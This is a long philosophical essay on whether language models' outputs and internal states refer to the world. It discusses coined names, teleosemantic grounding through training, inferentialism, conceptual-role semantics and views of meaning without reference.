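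Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a photocopy is meaningful only because the copier keeps the author's text intact, and a language model doesn't do this. They think readers give a chatbot's output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. The pretense can be useful, since a reader who interprets "bat" sensibly may learn that bats are mammals. Pepp argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human words get some of their meaning from what speakers believe and intend, and some from the language itself. A model's words have only the meaning that comes from the language, but Pepp does not consider that meaning an illusion.

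### Names that a model makes up

Bibliotechnism has more trouble with new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. The model described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate (the French commoners), served on the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and was executed when the Terror ended. "Marion Starlight" seems to refer to the revolutionary leader Robespierre. But it is very unlikely that anyone had called Robespierre that before, so the name could not have inherited its reference from the training text.

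The description may not settle whom "Marion Starlight" refers to, even if its words have derivative meaning. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by means of a description, but this one doesn't fit Robespierre perfectly. Emmanuel Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades, wrote the most famous pamphlet about the third estate. If the name refers to Robespierre, the detail about the pamphlet is a mistake, but calling it a mistake assumes that something besides the description determines who Marion Starlight is.

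Lederman and Mahowald propose a second test, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names parts of it and describes it using the names. They had not carried out the test systematically but expected models to pass it. The named parts would not have existed when people wrote the training text. Models that write software do something similar when they create a function, name it and use that name in the rest of the program.

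Could human intentions still explain what the new names refer to? Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities.

| Whose intentions might give the name its reference? | Objection |
|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers in training | Models without this training could probably coin names too |
| The model's creators | Identical models built for different purposes would differ in meaning |
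| The user who wrote the prompt | A program could produce the same prompt by chance, and the name would still seem to refer |
| The reader | Readers can also interpret marks left by the wind, which mean nothing |

They consider the appeal to readers the most promising. The objection to appealing to raters matters for Coelho Mollo and Millière because their teleosemantic account gives human feedback an important role in connecting models to the world. None of the objections is conclusive. For example, someone who thinks only users' intentions matter could deny that a name refers to anything when the prompt was an accident.

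A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. This would also help to predict how the model will answer further questions about her. According to interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson defended, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour more simply than other explanations do, or predicts its behaviour in a wider range of situations. For example, saying that someone wants coffee explains their behaviour much better than describing their cells does, whereas saying that an apple wants to fall explains its motion no better than gravity does.

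Lederman and Mahowald conclude that coined names are some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least for people who think interpretationism might be true. They add that having such states would not make models especially intelligent, since rabbits and spiders have them too. They also accept that the evidence supports a more modest explanation, in which something inside the model represents Robespierre but the model has no beliefs or intentions. Either explanation goes beyond bibliotechnism, because a library does not coin a name for Robespierre and then track whom the name refers to.

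### Reference without anyone taking the words to refer

Coined names suggest that some models do more than pass on meaning, but an externalist can hold that "Peano" in a chatbot's reply refers to Peano without accepting that conclusion. If the photocopied "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare, words can refer even when the machine that produced them doesn't take them to refer to anything. People can also take a word to refer when it doesn't, as nineteenth-century astronomers did with "Vulcan", their name for a nonexistent planet between Mercury and the Sun.

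Whether a machine's words refer is therefore a separate question from whether the strong claim is true. A photocopier produces words that refer, but hardly anyone would say it uses language. Defenders of the strong claim can accept everything Koch says about names and still deny that a chatbot uses them meaningfully.

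## Whether a model's internal states can be about the world

A photocopier can print a word that refers to Shakespeare although nothing inside it represents him. A language model is much more complex inside. Suppose researchers find a pattern of activity in a model that grows stronger whenever its input concerns rain in Lima. The pattern might represent rain in Lima, or only the fact that the text mentions rain and Lima. It might also represent nothing and merely correlate with such texts. Philosophers have debated the same question about frogs' internal states for decades.

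### How a state can be wrong

On the simplest theory, a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that causation is not enough, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains. If someone sees a cow on a dark night and takes it for a horse, the cow has caused the state that horses usually cause. On the simplest theory, that state represents "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person has made no mistake. The vervet monkeys' leopard call raised the same difficulty, because any apparent error can be counted as part of what the call means.

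Fred Dretske argued that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. The needle's position on a petrol gauge depends on both the fuel in the tank and the wiring. Because the needle's function is to indicate fuel, it is wrong if it points to "full" when the tank is empty, whatever moved it. A gauge gets its function from its designers, so its aboutness is derived. Dretske wanted functions that nobody assigns, and he found them in learning. An animal may have a state that happens to indicate ripe fruit. If learning gives that state control over reaching because it indicates ripe fruit, then indicating ripe fruit becomes the state's function, which it can fail to perform.

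Ruth Millikan relied more on natural selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped their owners survive by pumping blood, which is why hearts exist today. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. Millikan applied the same reasoning to signals inside an animal, focusing more on the parts that use a signal than on what produces it. Roughly, a signal represents whatever had to be true for the parts using it to do their job in the way that led selection to preserve them.

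On this account, a signal can be false most of the time. A rabbit that bolts at every rustle is usually running from nothing, but the signal that makes it bolt still means danger, because the few real foxes are the reason rabbits have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise point out that many false alarms can harm an animal less than one missed predator.

### What the frog's signal means

Some cells in a frog's eye respond to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at whatever sets them off. This is usually a fly at a pond, but frogs in a laboratory also snap at lead pellets. Most people would say that a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake, but it is hard to say what the mistake was.

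According to Millikan, the frog's signal means something like "frog food", because snapping helped past frogs only when they caught food. A signal set off by a pellet is therefore false. The philosopher Karen Neander thought the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to. In that case the signal is correct when a pellet rolls past, though acting on it does the frog no good. Fodor argued that natural selection cannot settle which account is right. If nearly all the dark specks around past frogs were flies, frogs that snapped at flies and frogs that snapped at specks would have eaten the same food.

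Dretske discussed a similar case. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere steer them down towards water without oxygen. If someone moves these bacteria to the southern hemisphere, the magnets steer them up towards oxygen, which kills them. Either the magnets have misrepresented the way to safe water, or they only ever represented the direction of magnetic north. Dretske thought that what a signal represents is clearer when an animal can detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ones. If a frog could recognise flies by sight, sound and smell, "small dark thing" would no longer describe what its signal tracked.

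Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adopts a test from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, which is to explain why a habit persisted. Frogs kept snapping at specks because the specks were nutritious, not because they were dark. This favours Millikan's reading, or one close to it. The same test applies to language models, since rain in Lima and texts that mention it go together in a training set much as flies and specks do at a pond.

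### Two conditions for grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière derive two conditions for referential grounding from these theories. A system's internal states must stand in the right causal-informational relations to the world, meaning that they carry information about things because of a causal connection with them. A history of selection must also have given the states the function of carrying this information.

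The conditions concern only referential grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that "and" and "or" may need only their relations to other words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that language models easily meet the causal-informational condition. People who have seen rain and eaten coconuts wrote the training text, and the world affected what they wrote. For example, writers tend to report events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered." A model's connection to the world is indirect, but so are many of ours. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. A model would be connected to things in the same way, although it depends on people's reports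 for everything, while humans do not.

Williams sees a significant obstacle here, because people often talk about things that are absent, imaginary or in the future. The word "coconut", for example, is poor evidence that a coconut is near the writer. However, a large collection of text carries plenty of other information about coconuts, such as that they grow on palms and contain liquid.

The selection condition is harder to meet. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rest their main argument on human feedback. In their simplified example, the judges always prefer the more truthful answer. Some internal states survive this training because they carry information about the world that helps the model answer truthfully. Carrying that information is therefore their function, and they misrepresent the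 world when they are inaccurate.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that training on feedback, a "relatively marginal procedure", could determine whether a model has intentionality, since pretrained models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that what a system can do and whether its states have content are separate questions, since many simple organisms have states with content.

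Their reply deals with Grindrod's objection, but real judges can reward only what seems true to them, and they sometimes reward flattery. A judge's beliefs and the facts usually go together, like specks and flies, so a model's states may come to track what judges believe. The facts help explain which states survive training when judges check the model's answers carefully, but explain much less when judges go by impressions. Human feedback should therefore ground a model's states about capital cities better than its states about rare diseases.

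Training on tasks that a computer can check partly avoids this problem. Such training can preserve an internal state that tracks a variable's value, because that state helps the model write working programs. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only correct answers can also encourage correct reasoning. But training on mathematics and programming problems doesn't give a model's states the function of tracking things like rain.

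Robots offer a broader range of outcomes. In a 2026 post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models trained on images, instructions, body positions and movements together. Some of these models' states persist because they help a robot change its surroundings in the intended way. Attaching a language model to a robot gives the model no new grounding unless the results of the robot's actions also shape the model's training. By the same reasoning, training an agent on whether it really bought a train ticket could select for states that track tickets. If training checked only for a confirmation message, it could select for states that track the message instead.

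### The same numbers with a different history

Because selection happens over time, two identical models can differ in what their states represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained one. They adapted the example from the philosopher Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman, a perfect copy of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Like Wheeler, they think history makes the difference. They think the lucky model's states represent nothing, because no training has determined what would count as success. Shea accepts that Swampman, too, would have no settled representational content at first, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* explains. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief training would begin to give the lucky model's states functions.

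In a less extreme case, a model has only pretraining but happens to end up with the same parameters as one that also learned from human feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that any states grounded by feedback in the other model are ungrounded in this one, even though the two models would give the same answers and respond the same way to every experiment on their internal states. If this is right, researchers sometimes need a model's training records, as well as the model itself, to discover what a state represents. Some will see this as a reason to reject the theory, though history matters elsewhere too, since a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of how it was made.

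### Does prediction select for tracking the world or the text?

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about the change and most continue to write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" is then wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict what people write. Williams thinks pretraining alone gives a model only the prediction task, because it rewards predicting a common falsehood as much as a common truth. He thinks human feedback can also give the model the task of getting the facts right.

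Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish between a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, and the ultimate functions that training may give it because they help it predict. They think pretraining may create ultimate functions in some domains. In a board game, for instance, the position of the pieces determines which moves are legal, so tracking the board would help a model predict moves. Williams agrees that this is possible. A model could represent Poland's real capital and then adjust its answer when it imitates someone who is bad at geography. Parts of a model may therefore represent the world even if the task of the whole model is to predict text.

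The town with the rain reporter provides a simple test. Suppose many reporters there have the same record as the original one, and each makes mistakes independently of the others. A model learns to predict each day's reports from a transcript. If *p* is the probability of rain given the reports so far, then

P(next reporter says "rain") = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)

| Reports so far | Probability of rain, *p* | Probability that the next report is "rain" |
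|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| "rain" | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| "rain", "rain" | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| "rain", "dry" | 0.30 | 0.34 |

An ideal predictor can calculate the right-hand column from *p*, which depends only on how many more reporters have said "rain" than "dry". Training might therefore favour a state that tracks *p*, and such a state would track both the weather and the balance of the reports. More transcripts of the same kind would not show which of these the state is about, just as more flies would not show whether a frog was after flies or specks.

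Shea's test again depends on why the state was useful. If the reporters all looked out of their windows, the weather explains why one report helped to predict the next. Reporters in another town might instead copy an official bulletin without looking outside, each making occasional mistakes, and produce the same transcripts. The bulletin would explain the model's success there. On this reading, the same internal state could be about the weather in one town and the bulletin in the other.

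This gives some support to the idea that pretraining can produce states about the world, but the case is weaker than it is for the frog. Food itself kept frogs alive, whereas correct predictions of text shape the model in both towns. A sceptic can say that only the text counts, because only the text affects training directly. *Statistical Structure Failure of Pointing* takes a similar position, arguing that a model compresses its training data in a way that preserves recurring patterns but not, as such, what particular expressions point to. In the two towns, the transcripts show that the reports have a common source, but not which one.

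### Why a map is about the territory

In a 2023 essay, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski defended a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The process might be evolution, learning, or a person choosing words to describe what they see.

Demski wanted to explain the common comparison of beliefs to maps. A paper map seems to need a reader who interprets it. But if the reader's beliefs are also maps, they seem to need a reader too, and so on. Optimisation can stop this regress, because a process such as evolution can shape a state to match an animal's surroundings without anybody interpreting it.

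It also explains why a map is about the territory but the territory is not about the map. Statistical information cannot explain this, because it runs equally in both directions. If *M* is a map and *T* is a territory, their mutual information, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is symmetric:

I(*M*; *T*) = I(*T*; *M*)

The original rain reporter's word, for instance, carries about 0.46 bits of information about the weather, and the weather carries the same amount about the word. The difference lies in which one people adjust when the two don't match. When a river changes course, mapmakers redraw the map rather than dig a new channel to fit the old map. With a blueprint, though, builders change the house to fit the drawing. Statements and commands have the same difference in direction of fit.

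The account also allows for mistakes. Some seventeenth-century maps show California as an island, but they are still maps of California because their makers were trying, with bad information, to match its coast.

Lies are harder for Demski's view to explain. Someone who says "It is raining" on a dry day has chosen the sentence to mislead rather than to reflect the weather, but the sentence still means that it is raining. A defender could appeal to the longer process by which the community came to use "rain" for rain, but would then have to explain why that process determines the meaning and the liar's choice does not. The same question arises for language models, because prediction, human feedback and tasks with checkable outcomes may each shape the same internal state differently.

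### A correspondence must do some work

Williams asks whether a system's internal states could represent the world by having a structure similar to the world's. Rats have place cells, brain cells that each become active when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the relations between cells match the relations between places. According to several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this match to find short routes.

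A match between internal states and things in the world is not enough for the states to represent those things, because matches are easy to find. Newman's objection about structure suggests this, and Williams adds two examples. Brain cells may differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to match some relation between objects outside. Distances in a frog's pattern of brain activity might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Nobody would say the brain cells represent the objects or the frog represents the asteroids.

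Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, which rules out the colours of brain cells. The match must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task, which rules out the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with catching flies.

Researchers have used probes to find patterns inside language models that match relations between colours, places and dates. Williams warns that such a match might be a coincidence or a by-product of the text. If people write about similar colours in similar ways, a model that uses only the patterns in their writing will also match the relations between the colours.

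He finds some evidence that models use the relations between their internal states. In one experiment, researchers extracted a vector that changed a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts could change "China" to "Beijing", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. This suggests that the relation between country and capital affects the model's processing. It doesn't show whether the relation has this effect because it matches real capitals or because it matches the words that people write together.

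Williams proposes changing a model's internal states to strengthen either their match with the world or their match with patterns in text. For example, people probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, its capital. Researchers could move the states closer to the real country-capital pairs or to the pairs mentioned most often, then compare the effects on the model's success. If moving them towards the real pairs helped more, the model would probably be exploiting a match with the world.

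What counts as success depends on the model's training. For a model with only pretraining, Williams would measure whether the change improved its predictions of text. For one trained on human feedback, he would measure whether its answers became more accurate. He criticises an earlier experiment in which researchers disturbed models' internal information about where cities are and found that the models became worse at naming the right countries. These models had only pretraining, so by his standard the researchers should have measured how well the models predicted text. They also didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing a match between the models' internal states and patterns in the text.

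His proposal would make the question about capitals testable, but it works only where the text and the world differ, as they do for Sydney and Canberra. In the rain reporters' town, the balance of reports and the probability of rain always agree, so nobody could strengthen an internal state's match with one without strengthening its match with the other.

### Contents that may be alien to us

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that philosophers should adapt externalism before applying it to AI systems. Existing theories of reference describe how people name babies, point at samples and intend to use words as others do. Cappelen and Dever treat these practices as human ways of meeting more general requirements, which a machine might meet differently. For example, a theory might require an event that connects a term to a thing, but not a naming ceremony.

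One example is an imaginary program that classifies loan applicants as high or low risk. An applicant whom the bank refuses may want to know whether the program's output really means that they are unlikely to repay. On an externalist view, examining the program's calculations is not enough to answer this, because the answer also depends on how the program came to be as it is and how it relates to the people it classifies.

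Cappelen and Dever also suggest that an AI system's contents may be alien to us. The loan program might group applicants in a way that matters for its task but matches no human concept. "High risk" would then be a poor translation of its output. In their Brains Blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously, because a model's training and its conditions for success are so unlike a human's.

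Alien content is plausible, since even the frog's signal has no exact equivalent in English. But it could become an excuse for finding content everywhere. If a state seems to respond to unrelated things, someone can always say that it represents an alien category that includes them all. This is the same problem as the cow on a dark night. A good case for alien content would therefore have to show when the state is wrong by its own standard, as well as when it is active.

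Rhee also thinks a simple link between a word and an object is too crude to explain reference. He proposes that words refer through referential profiles, organised sets of descriptions, memories, inferences, uses and corrections that together single something out. The profile of "Golden Gate Bridge" includes a city, a history and a familiar appearance. Humans build these profiles partly through perception and memory, and the profiles leave traces in text. Rhee suggests that training turns those traces into relations between numbers, which would give a model a derivative form of reference. His proposal helps explain how a model could use what it has inherited, but the reference still comes from the people who wrote the text.

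### Does aboutness require consciousness?

Some philosophers think all these theories leave out consciousness. Searle argued that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could in principle become conscious. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that conscious experience is the basic source of aboutness, and that anything else has it only through a connection with experience. If they are right, and language models have no experiences, then no training history could give their states original intentionality.

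The frog example helps to motivate this view. Selection doesn't seem to determine whether the frog's signals are about flies or specks, but a person thinking about rabbits seems to know that the thought is about rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. Perhaps conscious thought is definite in a way that a frog's signals are not. A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post objected more generally that causal relations might show that a state correlates with something, but that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it.

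Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept the point about the thermometer, since they do not claim that language models understand anything. They compare a model's states to cells in the visual system that detect edges. These cells sometimes respond to an edge that isn't there, as when people see a complete triangle in a drawing that contains only its corners. Scientists explain the illusion by saying that the cells misrepresent the scene, without assuming that the cells are conscious or know what an edge is.

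A defender of the consciousness view could consistently say that the cells only behave as if they represented edges, but this would mean reinterpreting a good deal of vision science. Putnam's Twin Earth example also weakens the appeal to definite thoughts. People on Earth and Twin Earth could have exactly the same experiences when they thought about "water", but according to Putnam they would be thinking about different liquids. Experience therefore does not fully determine what a thought is about, though it may help determine it.

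Another reader raised a better objection, asking how a model's states differ from those of an industrial controller, which engineers also adjust until it guides a machine successfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that some controllers also represent things in a very simple way. But then showing that a language model has states about rain would tell us much less about its use of language than it first seemed to. A controller can represent the temperature of a furnace without taking anything, including its own readings, to be true or false. To treat "It is raining in Lima" as a claim about the weather, a model would need to keep track of what the sentence means separately from its own estimate of the weather, so that the two could disagree.

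## The case that meaning does not depend on representing the world

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a speaker can use language meaningfully without first connecting words to things in the world. They start with what people do with words, or how words relate to one another, and regard reference as secondary, optional or an illusion.

Three sentences make good test cases for theories of meaning: "It is raining in Lima," said on a dry day; "Unicorns have one horn," in a children's book; and "Seven is prime," said by a teacher. The first is easy to understand as a failed description of Lima. The other two are harder to explain this way, because "unicorn" refers to nothing and nobody can observe the number seven.

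### The builder and the assistant

St Augustine described learning a language as learning which object each word names. Wittgenstein (1953) argued in *Philosophical Investigations* that this picture fits only a small part of language. He imagined a builder and an assistant whose language has only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab, as he has learned to do.

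Wittgenstein allows us to say that "slab" stands for a kind of stone, perhaps to correct someone who thinks it means a block. But he thinks this adds nothing to a description of how a builder and his assistant use the word. In his example, they also use letters as numerals. When the builder calls "d slab", the assistant recites the alphabet as far as "d" and takes one slab for each letter. We can say that "d" stands for a number just as "slab" stands for a stone, but the two words are used in quite different ways.

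Wittgenstein uses the term "language-game" for words together with the activities they are part of. "Five slabs" is a report in a game where the assistant counts a pile, and an order in a game where the builder wants slabs. His examples of language-games include reporting an event, making up a story and solving a problem in arithmetic. The three test sentences therefore belong to different games, and he would not expect one relation to the world to explain the meaning of all three.

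If the builder's assistant uses language meaningfully, he seems to be a counterexample to the strong claim, because he has to fetch a slab when he hears "Slab!" but doesn't have to treat the call as true or false. However, the game includes real slabs, and someone who had only a transcript of the builder's calls could not play it.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, used Wittgenstein's ideas to make this point about machines. A language model might complete one prompt with "Neil Armstrong", another with "the Shire" and a third with "little star". To a human reader, the first answer is about the Moon landing, the second is about a novel, and the third only repeats a nursery rhyme. Shanahan argued that to the model all three are just likely sequences of words, because it has no access to a reality it could check them against. He was discussing a bare model and allowed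 that a larger system might have such access, as systems with a camera or a search tool now do to some degree.

### The parrot that says "That's red!"

The philosopher Robert Brandom sets a higher standard than Wittgenstein does. In *Articulating Reasons*, he calls the builder's game vocal but not yet verbal, because nobody in it gives or asks for reasons.

His best-known example is a parrot that has learned to say "That's red!" when it sees something red. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, he supposes that the parrot speaks in just the same circumstances as a human observer. Only the human is making a claim, because a person who calls something red is committed to its being coloured and can't also call it green all over, while the parrot takes on no such commitments by making the noise.

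According to Brandom's inferentialism, the content of a sentence is its role in reasoning. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. Suppose Ana says that it is raining in Lima. Her listeners count her as committed to whatever follows, such as that water is falling from the sky in Peru. They also count her as provisionally entitled to conclusions that her claim makes reasonable, such as that the roads are slippery, and no longer entitled to say that the weather in Lima is dry. She has also given them permission to repeat her claim, and she must defend it if somebody challenges her.

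In this system, errors first appear as conflicts between commitments. Brandom's example is a microbiologist who infers from a patient's symptoms that some bacteria are *E. coli*, which should not turn purple under a certain stain. She applies the stain and sees purple. She is now committed to two incompatible claims and entitled to neither until she finds out what went wrong.

One of her claims came from reasoning and the other from looking at a slide. Brandom calls observations like this language-entry moves, and actions that result from a commitment language-exit moves. They separate his own view from a more extreme one:

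| View | Claim |
|---|---|
| Weak inferentialism | Nothing has conceptual content without a role in inference |
| Strong inferentialism | Such a role is enough for content, if it includes when people apply a word and what they do as a result |
| Hyperinferentialism | Inferences from sentence to sentence are enough |

Brandom defends strong inferentialism but doesn't deny that language represents the world. He wants to explain representation in terms of inference, whereas most philosophers do the reverse. He thinks speakers who give and ask for reasons come to treat the things they talk about as settling whether they are right. A competent speaker, on this theory, probably does take words to be about the world, so the theory may not help refute the strong claim.

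His followers disagree about language models. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, Arai and Tsugawa (2024) think inferentialism suits these models well. A model can learn from examples of use to infer "This is a fruit" from "This is an apple", without anyone programming in the rule that all apples are fruit. They suggest that text-only models fit hyperinferentialism and that models which also take images could fit strong inferentialism.

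Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Brandom's work. He argues that a model's output counts as a claim only because people treat it as one, since only people undertake commitments and answer for them. On his view, no behaviour could show that a model makes claims of its own, because making claims depends on a speaker's standing among other speakers, not on its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing.

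Fenoglio is closer to Brandom, who bases content on commitments, not just on patterns of inference. But on Fenoglio's criterion, a machine could spot and correct every false weather report it received and still make no claims. We can therefore learn little from his argument about what a machine gains by taking words to represent the world.

### Concepts that depend on one another

Conceptual-role semantics applies a similar idea to states inside a brain or computer. It holds that a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decision-making (Block 1997, *Semantics, Conceptual Role*). Someone uses "and" with its usual meaning if they infer "p and q" from "p" together with "q", and infer each of them from "p and q". Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, because none of these terms can be defined without the others.

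Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use this theory to defend models trained on text. They first point out that many meaningful terms have no referent. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", though none exist, and "perpetual motion machine", though such a machine is impossible. People can also work out that a King of San Francisco would live in the Presidio.

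Piantadosi and Hill also argue that reference doesn't settle the meaning of words that do have referents. We can imagine postage stamps that are made of glass, are larger than a house, or are made by intelligent ants out of pheromones. Nobody considered all of these when learning the term "postage stamp". We recognise them as stamps because we know roughly what a stamp does: somebody pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

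If relations like these make up much of a word's meaning, a model that has learned them has learned part of the meaning. Piantadosi and Hill think a model can learn these relations from text because human concepts produced the text, much as physicists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. In their view, the octopus on the cable knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like.

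The stamp example shows that learning a word is not the same as learning a list of objects. It is less effective against externalism, because people's past dealings with letters and payments may help determine what "stamp" applies to. Relations among concepts also do not determine what the whole network is about since, as Block points out, the network around "water" could be the same on Earth and Twin Earth.

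Some defenders of conceptual roles respond by dividing meaning into an internal role and a separate connection to the world. Others, including Harman in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, extend the role to include interactions with the world, so that the role of "water" includes drinking it. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, accepts that an outside observer can describe a connection to the world, but thinks the internal role is enough to explain how someone understands language.

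Fodor objected that a computer that looks up "Napoleon won at Waterloo" finds only more words, not Napoleon himself. This is a serious problem if a word's role lies entirely inside the machine, but not if its role includes causes and effects outside it.

Søgaard thinks that language models have already learned more than relations between expressions. Programs can match the word vectors of two languages to produce a bilingual dictionary without being given any translations. He thinks this would be impossible if models had learned only relations between expressions. But Piantadosi and Hill cite the same kind of result in favour of conceptual roles, and their interpretation seems at least as natural. If "dog" and the German "Hund" play matching roles among the other words of their languages, a program can pair them even if neither is connected to dogs.

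Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different problem. Someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from "brown" or "cow" alone. If every inference is part of meaning, the meaning of "brown cow" doesn't follow from the meanings of its parts, and it is hard to explain how people understand new phrases. Block replies that a theorist can count only some inferences as part of meaning, such as the one from "brown cow" to "cow". Arai and Tsugawa prefer to accept that meanings combine less neatly than Fodor and Lepore assumed. They note that a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" from text in the same way. That may be true, but speakers sometimes need to distinguish what a word means from what they believe about the world. Someone who thinks brown cows are dangerous and then meets a gentle one should revise that belief without changing what they mean by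 "cow".

### Language that continues itself

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, takes a more radical position. His essay, from May 2026, begins with imaginary clay tablets from a lost civilisation. Nobody can translate them, but someone finds an algorithm that predicts the symbols on the right side of each tablet from those on the left. We would still want to know what the symbols meant. Barenholtz then replaces the tablets with the internet and the algorithm with a language model. His argument runs roughly as follows:

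1. A language model has only relations between words. It has never seen red, but it has learned where "red" falls in relation to "blood", "firetruck" and "stop".
2. It can nevertheless produce fluent language.
3. Language therefore contains enough structure to generate its own continuations, a property that Barenholtz calls autogenerative.
4. Human brains probably use this structure too.
5. So language doesn't work by describing reality, even in people. It produces more language, mental images and coordinated action.

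Language models are good evidence for step 3, at least for written language. But people created that structure, often while talking about things around them. Phillip Hart, a reader of the essay, commented that children learn words such as "mummy" from adults who use them to refer to people, and that the patterns come later. Another reader, John Bishop, drew on the linguist Roy Harris to argue that models reveal the structure of an archive of past speech, not of language itself.

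Step 4 needs evidence about brains. A player piano can perform a sonata from holes in a roll of paper, but this doesn't show that pianists play without listening. Barenholtz observes that we often begin sentences without knowing how they will end. That fits both his theory and the ordinary view that we know what we want to describe and find the words as we go.

Step 5 would not follow even if step 4 were true. A clerk may write a total one digit at a time, and the total is still right or wrong. Similarly, a brain might generate each word from the words before it and still produce a true description of the weather.

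The scholar Leif Weatherby holds a related but more modest view. According to Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), he thinks text does not have to refer to the physical world, though it may often do so.

### Unicorns and prime numbers

Words like "unicorn" and "dragon" are a problem for any theory on which a word's meaning is simply what it refers to. Both refer to nothing, so on such a theory they would have the same meaning. All the positions above allow the two words to differ in meaning. A conceptual-role theorist can point to the unicorn's links with horses and the dragon's with fire, and Barenholtz can point to the different words that tend to follow each word. For Wittgenstein, each word has its uses in telling stories.

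But a sentence can describe the world even if one of its words refers to nothing. Anyone who understands "There is a unicorn in the zoo" knows what the zoo would have to contain for the sentence to be true, which is how they know it is false. Physicists understand "perpetual motion machine" well enough to say that nobody will ever build one. So a word can be meaningful without a referent, but the strong claim requires only that speakers take their words to represent something, as the astronomers who believed in Vulcan did.

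"Seven is prime" is a better counterexample. A pupil can check it without looking at anything, by using the rules of arithmetic to divide seven by each number from two to six and getting a remainder every time. Brandom agrees that the most abstract parts of mathematics involve inferences that need no connection to perception or action. Some philosophers hold that seven is an abstract object, in which case the sentence is about something. If they are wrong, a machine that did only pure mathematics might use its language meaningfully without taking it to be about anything, and the strong claim would need an exception.

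Arithmetic is less helpful to Barenholtz, because false statements about numbers can read well. "Fifty-one is prime" sounds plausible but is false, since 51 is 3 × 17. If most writers made this mistake, "prime" would be the likely continuation of "Fifty-one is" and would still be wrong.

Conceptual-role theorists also have trouble explaining mistakes. Block discusses Kripke's puzzle about someone who says that 57 + 65 = 5. The person may have added wrongly, or may be correctly using "+" for a strange operation that gives the same results as addition everywhere else. If everything a person does with "+" contributes to its meaning, no answer can be a mistake, just as the frog could never be wrong if its signal meant whatever set it off. One reply is that people are disposed to correct their slips, but critics answer that those corrections might fit the strange operation as well. Brandom avoids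 part of this problem by holding that meaning depends on which moves are correct, regardless of which moves people tend to make, but he then has to explain what makes a move correct.

### A false report on a dry day

The weather report is the hardest of the three cases for anyone who wants to explain meaning without reference to the world. "It is raining in Lima" has the same implications whether or not it is raining there, and a novel can be as consistent as a history book. Hyperinferentialism, which explains meaning only by inferences between sentences, therefore can't explain what is wrong with reporting rain on a dry day.

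Barenholtz's tablets have the same limitation. Suppose they are a granary's accounts, with deliveries on the left and totals on the right. The algorithm could expose a scribe who added up the deliveries wrongly, but not one who recorded ten sacks when only eight had arrived and then added correctly. To catch the second scribe, someone would have to know that the symbols were about sacks of grain.

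According to Bishop, Barenholtz holds that a statement's meaning lies in its capacity to generate language, images and perceptual confirmation. He might therefore say that a false report of rain fails because it leads people to expect wet streets and they find dry ones. But if a cleaning truck had just washed the streets, people would see what they expected and the report would still be false.

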